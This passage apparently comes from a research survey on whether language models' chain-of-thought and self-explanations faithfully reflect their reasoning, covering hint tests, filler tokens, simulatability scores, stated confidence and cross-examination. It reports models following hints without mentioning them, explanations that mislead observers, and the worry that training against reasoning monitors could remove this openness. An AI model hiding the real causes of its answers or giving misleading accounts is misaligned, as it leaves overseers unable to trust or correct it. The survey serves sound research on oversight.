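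Tests of this kind and hint tests may not detect the same failures. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models started with a strong belief about a question, they tended to give the same answer with and without reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak.

Cutting a chain also removes information, which makes the score a poor target for training. When *CRoS* (2026) rewarded models for answers that changed after a cut, the models wrote shorter and less informative reasoning. Their answers then depended more on guessing, and a guess is likely to change wherever the cut falls. Under two rewards of this type, only 27% and 30% of the chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the paper's own reward, which uses scrambled chains. Models rewarded for sensitivity to inserted mistakes explored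 and corrected themselves less. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a chain is worth reading.

### Text that helps the model but not the reader

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether its benefit came from the extra computation rather than the words. They found that the dots did not raise accuracy. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) later showed that dots could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, though only in small models with suitable training.

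Dots can help because a language model performs calculations at every token, and later tokens can use the results. Extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel. They can't entirely replace written steps, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and only a written result can go back in at the first layer as input to the next step. According to Pfau and colleagues, written steps can let a model solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but filler tokens such as dots can't.

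Recent large models benefit from filler text without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. On questions that add two recalled facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. The content of the filler made little difference as long as it was orderly, and filler placed before the question did not help.

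To test whether the model was using these positions, Brauer and colleagues copied its stored internal state at the dots from one question into another. The two questions added the same number to different facts. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer.

The dots give a reader no usable information, but the model's internal states do. Brauer and colleagues projected these states onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and had a language model pick out the likely intermediate values. For a question about the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, these would be 74, 6 and their sum, 80. The method found the right values 82–94% of the time without labelled examples. However, all the tasks had clear intermediate values, and the method requires access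 to the model's internals.

Written reasoning steps can also help a model without meaning what they appear to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with step-by-step solutions from a formal solver, so that a program could check every step. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes reached correct answers through invalid steps. Other models, trained on steps unrelated to the problem being solved, performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

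*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a similar result for existing Llama and Qwen models, which did better at question answering after training on incorrect steps than on correct ones. The models sometimes produced correct steps with a wrong answer, or incorrect steps with a correct answer.

These studies show that improved accuracy is not evidence that the text describes the model's computation. They do not show that ordinary chains of thought are equally uninformative, because the models in them had learned from corrupted examples or had received filler in place of words. In Lanham's algebra test, by contrast, the models plainly used the numbers they had written.

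### From omission to uninformative text

The hint test shows that an explanation left out one cause. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the explanation is incomplete, but its other steps may still have mattered to the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* defines unfaithfulness as leaving out information relevant to the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any verbal account of a model's computation has to be selective, so a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is fair when the hint only decides between two options the model was already weighing, but it is less convincing when the hint was the sole reason for the answer and the text argues for something else, as in the example about fish.

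METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests whether such text can still reveal that a model used a hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made two main changes to Anthropic's version of the test. It replaced multiple-choice questions, which a model might answer correctly by chance, with mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It also wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required calculation, such as a note that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2.

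Suppose a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The model gives a false source for the calculation but shows every step. METR calls this a failure of strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, but not of relaxed faithfulness, which the model can satisfy by writing out just the main steps. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

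METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate was still about 99% for the easiest clues, which the models often didn't mention. In this setting, an explanation can therefore be informative even if it doesn't mention the clue.

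Two features of the experiment may make the detector look more reliable than it would be in practice. The runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems it had solved at least once. The detector may therefore have partly responded to a failed attempt followed by a sudden answer, rather than to traces of the clue itself. Clue use was also common in the test. If only 1 run in 100 used a clue, the same error rates would produce almost four false alarms for every correct detection.

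Explanations have uses other than detecting a hint. Mayne and colleagues, for example, test whether self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to other questions. A chain of thought that omits a hint might be little help with this, even if a detector finds it suspicious, because the reader doesn't know which feature to look for in those questions.

### Newer models and the fading signal

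The hint test only works on models that follow hints. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the model used the hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". When it did use them, it was about as faithful as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that Anthropic no longer had a viable dedicated test of faithfulness. Anthropic still expected the model's reasoning to be useful for safety, because reviewers had found no clearly misleading examples in a large sample from training. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because reviewers who don't know what caused an answer can't notice when the reasoning leaves it out.

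The score is also less reliable when models follow fewer hints. Suppose 2% of answers would move to the hinted option by chance when the model answers again, and the hint moves another 2%. The hint would then have influenced only half of the counted answers, so a model that mentioned every hint it used would score only 50%. METR had the same problem when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time. METR had to write an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, which may also have made the models more likely to mention them.

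Evidence from 2026 suggests that the signal has weakened but not vanished. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on hints that pointed to wrong answers. Each model faced 60 questions that it could answer correctly at least sometimes, so that errors from not knowing the answer would not be mistaken for following the hint. For all 11 models, the rate of following a simple hint without mentioning it was higher than the rate of choosing the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With only 60 questions per model, noise could explain the smallest differences but not the largest.

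Models rarely followed a hint silently when it required calculation, and the largest excess was 5 points. One such hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as the letter at position (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C. When models did follow a hint of this kind, they worked it out in the chain of thought. This matches an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Gemini models. Silent following may have dropped partly because some models could not solve the hint or did not try to.

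Dhoot also found that how much a model needed written reasoning to solve a hint was barely related to how often it followed the hint without mentioning it. Even when models could solve the hint without written reasoning, they left it unmentioned in less than 30% of cases. Dhoot suggests that this openness may come from training and could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

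## Experiments that predict a model's behaviour from its explanation

Hint tests reveal little once models stop following the hints. Researchers can instead show an observer a model's explanation for one answer and have the observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. If the explanation states the criteria the model used, the observer should predict more accurately with it than without it. This test works on any model whose answers depend on the details of a question, even one that no hint can mislead.

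### From the same question to a new one

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as a task in which an observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the model's output for the original input and predicts its output for an altered one.

Forward simulation has a weakness when the explanation is ordinary text. If a model writes that a patient's symptoms point to heart disease, the observer can read off the answer without learning how the model judges patients. Hase, Zhang and colleagues worked on this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), using automated observers instead of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites their paper for the warning that an explanation can leak the predicted label. According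 to Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the 2020 team also trained models to write explanations that made their answers easier to predict.

Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids the leak, because an explanation of one answer rarely states the answer to another question. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to large language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). People read a model's explanation of one answer and guessed how the model would answer follow-up questions. The researchers scored each explanation on generality, the diversity of the questions for which it lets a reader guess the model's answer, and on precision, the share of those guesses that match the model's answers.

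The models' explanations often misled readers about the models' behaviour. Scores for how well the explanations predicted behaviour did not correlate with how plausible they were. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Precision alone does not show how much the explanation helped, since the same readers might have guessed eight of the ten answers without it. Some follow-up questions also tested knowledge that no explanation would contain. In one example, the model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea was that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader could understand the explanation perfectly and still predict the model's answer wrongly, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate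 of a dollar bill's weight.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide simulatability gain, the rise in an observer's accuracy, by the largest rise that was possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the observer's accuracy after seeing only the original question and the model's answer, and A₁ is the accuracy after seeing the explanation as well. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 10 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, because the observer's errors fall from 30 in 100 questions to 20. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is only 5 points, but the normalised gain is one half because half of the errors are removed.

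A normalised gain of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse. The normalised gain is very sensitive to chance when the observer already predicts well without the explanation. A random shift of one percentage point in A₁ changes it by about 3 points when A₀ is 0.70, but by 50 points when A₀ is 0.98.

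### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues built their questions by turning rows of data into short descriptions, each with two possible answers. Six of the seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who may resign, incomes in the 1994 US census and a bank's marketing campaign. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car with failed brakes must either go straight or swerve, and people or animals die either way.

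For each description in the first six datasets, the researchers chose a second row that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Using real rows avoids the impossible patients that automatic editing can create. For the moral dilemmas, they generated pairs of scenarios with the same types of characters in different numbers. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

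Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. The researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some explanations may have influenced the answers. Five language models, including four of the 18, then acted as observers. Each predicted the model's answer to the second question of every pair, first without the explanation and then with it.

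On average, the explanations helped for every one of the 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are the models with the lowest and highest gains, along with three of the larger commercial ones:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
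| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Larger Qwen 3 models had higher normalised gains, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. More time to reason made no measurable difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly.

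Part of the gain came from observers being less likely to predict a change when the model gave the same answer to both questions. They made this mistake in 17–39% of cases without the explanation and 12–20% with it. An explanation might have this effect just by making the first answer seem well supported, even if it gives the wrong reasons.

The benefit also depended on the observer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini, the stronger observer, also had a smaller proportional drop in errors, about 23% compared with 34%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none of their observers was among the strongest models of the time, so better observers might gain more or less.

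Models also reported their confidence in each answer. The gain was 11.9 points for high-confidence answers and 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. The high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% of the time, compared with 68%), so higher accuracy does not explain their larger gain.

For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also gave observers the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The chain of thought was less helpful for predicting the model's next answer, although it averaged 722 words compared with the explanation's 135. The researchers suggest that observers may have struggled to find the important features in so much text, whereas the explanation directly answered a request for reasons.

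### Explanations that mislead

The normalised gain varied widely by topic. Across all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some models, observers predicted moral choices less accurately after reading the explanations. The normalised gain on these dilemmas was −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's behaviour wrongly after reading it. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with an overall range of roughly 5–15%. Some observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so these figures don't exactly measure how often explanations caused the errors.

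In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the car to continue ahead again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

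The answers fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the stated principle. However, two answers, each from a single run, cannot establish that preference, because the model might have chosen differently on another run.

Most failures did not involve sensitive characteristics. In the breast cancer questions, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common in pairs that differed in radiation therapy as in other pairs. In the income questions, differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect on the rate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures came mainly from the models' difficulty in describing how they used relevant features, not from concealed social bias. However, their questions included no clear incentive for concealment, so the result may not hold where one exists.

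### Swapping explanations between models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one from a different model, by pointing out which features usually matter in heart disease or by persuading the observer to stick with the first answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They also left out observers from the families involved, in case observers were better at interpreting models from their own family.

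The swap holds the question and the answer constant and keeps whatever help a plausible explanation gives in general. It removes only what was specific to the original model's explanation. The researchers used the top models in each family, so that the replacements would also be well written. The normalised gains were:

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference (points) |
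|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even against those of stronger models. But the replacements still gave 88–95% of the benefit, so an observer could have learned most of the same things from another model that happened to agree. The differences are in normalised gain and correspond to only about half a percentage point to a little over one point of accuracy.

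An example about employees shows how a model's own explanation can help observers predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. The main reason in GPT-5.2's explanation was the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's explanation listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed on a second question, which described someone with more education and longer service. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when they were given its own explanation, but all five got it wrong when they were given Claude's.

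Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge. A simpler possibility for reasoning models is that their explanations are better because they have access to their own chain of thought, which the other model lacked. Another model given the same chain of thought might have written an equally good explanation.

The notes can't account for the whole advantage. The Gemma 3 models do not write such reasoning, yet their own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 points, or 0.8 points when the researchers included every Gemma 3 model. In a separate comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the advantage with reasoning switched off was 3.4 points for Claude and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, although the second estimate is imprecise.

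The test also put the outsider at a disadvantage, because the other model was explaining its own decision and not trying to describe the model under study. An outsider shown hundreds of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might have noticed that it gives great weight to length of service, and might have explained its answer just as well. The swap therefore shows that models can give the same answer for different reasons, and that their explanations partly reflect the difference. It is weaker evidence that a model has self-knowledge that no outsider could obtain.

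### Answers that change from run to run

Sometimes a prediction fails because the model is inconsistent, not because the explanation is wrong. A language model may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no" on the next. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests should not treat single runs as definitive, because both answers and explanations can vary. They do not discuss simulatability, but their argument applies to it too, since Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question in their main experiment.

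To measure how much variation in a model's answers limits prediction, Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B answer the second questions many times. They then calculated how often an observer would be right by always predicting a model's most common answer to each question. If a model says "yes" in eight runs out of ten, this observer is right 80% of the time, and no explanation could help anyone do better.

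The highest normalised gain this observer could reach was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about 22 points of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and 9 points of Gemma's, and the remaining 42 and 56 points have other causes. This is less than half of the shortfall in both models, although the objection is correct that a perfect score was impossible. Random variation might matter more for models that nobody has checked in this way.

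Randomness in a model's answers doesn't fully excuse an explanation that fails to predict them either. If a model is close to undecided, a faithful explanation should include that fact, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. A difference between the model's answers for two patients might then reflect the wording of their descriptions instead of their symptoms. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen3-32B on three datasets, and the normalised gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. This suggests that the average is stable, but individual answers could still have changed and cancelled out.

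### What people gained

Language models made all of these predictions, and people might use the same explanations differently. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, recruited 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that require facts they don't state.

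In one case, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The volunteers had to predict what it would answer if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The explanation mentioned the difference in shape and weight, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would probably damage them. A reader couldn't tell which of these reasons the model's answer depended on.

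The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations always came in the second round, so practice may have contributed to both changes. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their figures are better evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

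The volunteers' comments suggest why the effect was small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one volunteer read that programmes offer free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Sometimes a volunteer abandoned a correct guess after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

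Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers and found much larger gains, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But these observers, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong prediction. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1 guessed on 76.8% of questions without the chain of thought and on 91.9% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

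The explanation still had some value, because GPT-4.1 answered more questions with it and was no less accurate. If GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, the explanation would have raised its accuracy from about 78% to 85%. That 7-point gain is similar to those Mayne and colleagues report, and half the original figure.

Results from language-model observers may not carry over to people. When Hong and Roth compared the two on the same questions, the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also raises the concern that language models acting as observers can bypass explanations. An observer that ignored the explanation would show no gain, which could make explanations look less useful than they are. But an observer could also use the medical facts in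 an explanation to reason about the next patient by itself, and its gain would then be weak evidence about the model's reasons. The small losses in the swap test suggest that observers do this fairly often.

The type of follow-up question also affects the results. The volunteers gained 6 points on questions that added context to the original, but lost 2 on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Any single estimate of how much explanations help therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

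### Less structured questions

Explanations have been less useful when the inputs are not tables of features. Hase and Potts had a language model write varied follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different entity or with "most" changed to "least". They kept only the questions on which the model under study and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer could not predict the model's answer by giving its own.

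GPT-OSS-120B's chain of thought added only 1.5 percentage points to the observer's accuracy on tests of logic and of ethical judgments about justice. Hase and Potts then trained the model by rewarding reasoning that led to correct predictions, which increased the benefit to 2.4 points on logic and 3 on justice. On two other tests, of everyday ethics and law, accuracy rose after training because the model's answers had become more consistent and an observer could predict them better without reading its reasoning.

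Training can have a much larger effect when the behaviour follows a simple rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to explain when it would refuse harmful requests, and the normalised gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. A version that changed both the explanations and the behaviour reached 0.66. When training changes both, a high score may partly reflect the model learning to act in line with its explanations, which is useful but different from learning to describe what it already did.

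In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of longer outputs, where there is no fixed list of answers to choose from. The explanations helped people predict what a model would include in news summaries, but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. When an answer depends on a fact, such as the weight of a dollar bill, the model's explanation of a different answer may not help people predict it.

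*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general benefit. The researchers searched a large collection of real conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

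An observer read the conversation and predicted whether an edit of this kind would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if the change was 15 points or less. This makes the results much less sensitive to random variation than comparing single answers would.

In one study, two Qwen models explained their own behaviour to five observers, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions of the models' behaviour. Training the models to write better explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made specific claims that were often wrong. Tools that read a model's internal states did not help the observers either.

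Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient description lists about ten features, so an explanation has a good chance of naming the ones that matter, whereas a long conversation contains many possible causes, and a model may not mention that a variable's name misled it. Karvonen and colleagues also selected mistakes and unusual behaviour, which may be harder to explain than ordinary answers. Their observers could read the model's whole response before seeing its explanation, so the explanation had less to add.

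Even the positive results on tabular data reveal little about multi-step reasoning. To predict whether a model will say that a patient has heart disease, an observer needs to know which features the model treats as important and whether each makes that answer more or less likely. The observer hardly needs to know the order in which the model considered them or any intermediate conclusions it reached. An explanation that named the right symptoms could therefore score just as well even if all the steps it gave from symptoms to diagnosis were made up.

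When there are only two possible answers, a correct prediction is also weak evidence about the model's reasons, because a guess is right half the time. Predicting the exact result of a long calculation would be a harder test, but a false explanation could still pass it, as the one about carrying the 1 would.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) moves closer to multi-step problems by applying normalised simulatability gain to multiple-choice questions that models answer with step-by-step reasoning. The observer is told to identify what the model's reasoning relied on and apply the same process to a new question. But the observer still predicts only the final choice, so the score does not show whether the model would reach it by the same steps.

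## Experiments that question a model about its own answer

Someone who wants to know more about a model's answer can also ask the model directly, for example whether a diagnosis is right, how sure the model is, or whether it left anything out. Such questions are easy to ask and need no access to the model's internals. The studies in this section mostly take the replies literally, so "yes" counts as a yes.

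### Asking whether an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a team at Anthropic showed a model a question and the model's own earlier answer, for example that George Washington was the first US president. They then asked the model whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made them much better calibrated, but did less to improve the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its attempts before asking about one of them also helped. In one question about the third president, the five attempts include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, which is evidence against Monroe. Showing the attempts helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

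A model that replies "True" to a proposed answer is judging that the answer is correct, not reporting how it reached that answer. The model has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the answer itself.

### Stated confidence

Users who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask it to state its confidence as a number or in words. The model generates this statement as ordinary text, so "90%" may not match its token probabilities or how often it is right.

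*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

To vary difficulty precisely, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across all ranges, reasoning models' confidence averaged 53.5%, compared with a true probability of 54.2%, while the other models' confidence averaged 66.5%, compared with 52.8%.

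ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

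The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human tester with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. However, being right more often also lowers the Brier score. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence on every question. The tester was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% on every question. The tester therefore gained more than Gemini from knowing which answers to doubt, although one person is a very small sample.

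A model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still help rank problems by how likely the model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of resolving each one. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved (AUROC 0.714). It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, these rates are imprecise. The model gave its estimates before attempting the problems, so they show how well it judged a task rather than a finished answer.

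Stated confidence does not always rank answers this well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an AUROC of only 0.53–0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for a separately calibrated measure of confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against using stated scores for fine distinctions when they cluster near 9 or 10 out of 10. The tone of a prompt could raise stated confidence without making it more informative. Asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities in its stated confidence was not enough to make it do so.

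### Where the stated number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model invents a confidence figure only when asked for one. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions, and examined the model's internal state at the line break just after its answer. The model processes this position before it reads the request to rate the answer, so any information about confidence there can't be a response to the request.

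Kumaran and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the line break from an answer it had rated with low confidence into one it had rated with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect. The state also explained differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not. The researchers conclude that the model assesses its answer while producing it and retrieves that assessment later. Restoring the state at this one position after disrupting the answer only partly restored the stated confidence, so other routes probably contribute.

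Stated confidence can be more faithful than the explanation about carrying the 1, because it draws on something the model computed when it answered. But the model may have a better internal estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent their accuracy along one direction in their internal states and their stated confidence along another. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

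### Cross-examination

A witness who gives a false account may contradict it when a lawyer asks about its consequences. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, applied this idea to factual claims, with one language model as the examiner and another as the examinee. The same model can play both roles with different prompts. The examination has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers.
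2. The examiner reads the answers and asks further questions if it has any, for up to five turns.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. This time the examinee named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage and Zeus's wife. The examiner asked a follow-up question about Hymenaeus and then rejected the original claim.

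Cohen and colleagues compared this method with simply asking the model whether it was sure. The table shows the results when GPT-3 played both roles and rejected a claim if at least two of three examinations went against it. Each cell gives the share of wrong claims that the method rejected, then the share of its rejections that were justified:

| Question set | "Are you sure?" | Cross-examination |
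|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 18%, 75% | 78%, 81% |
| TriviaQA | 20%, 80% | 72%, 83% |
| Natural Questions | 21%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| PopQA | 23%, 75% | 71%, 82% |

An admission of doubt was fairly good evidence of an error, but the model rarely admitted any. Cross-examination caught more than three times as many errors, though it took six or seven questions per examination on average. The scoring also helped it somewhat, because the researchers counted examinations without a clear verdict, about 9–15% of cases, as rejections.

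Some of the gain may come from asking the same question again, rather than from finding contradictions between a claim and its consequences. The researchers read 96 examinations and found that the examiner had rephrased the original question in about 60% of them. If the model answers correctly the second time, the difference between its two answers reveals the first mistake without any deeper questioning. But the later rounds also helped. Without them, the share of errors caught fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points.

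Cross-examination fails to expose a false claim when the examinee's wrong answers are consistent with each other. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked for the number of vertices, it repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each one. Both answers are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered the examiner's questions incorrectly.

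### Questions about an explanation

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from factual claims to self-explanations. Its system takes a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and the model's explanation. It breaks the question and explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, and looks for patterns, such as two statements where the object of one is the subject of the other. A language model turns the pattern into a yes-or-no question, and the system works out which reply would agree with the explanation. A different reply counts as an inconsistency.

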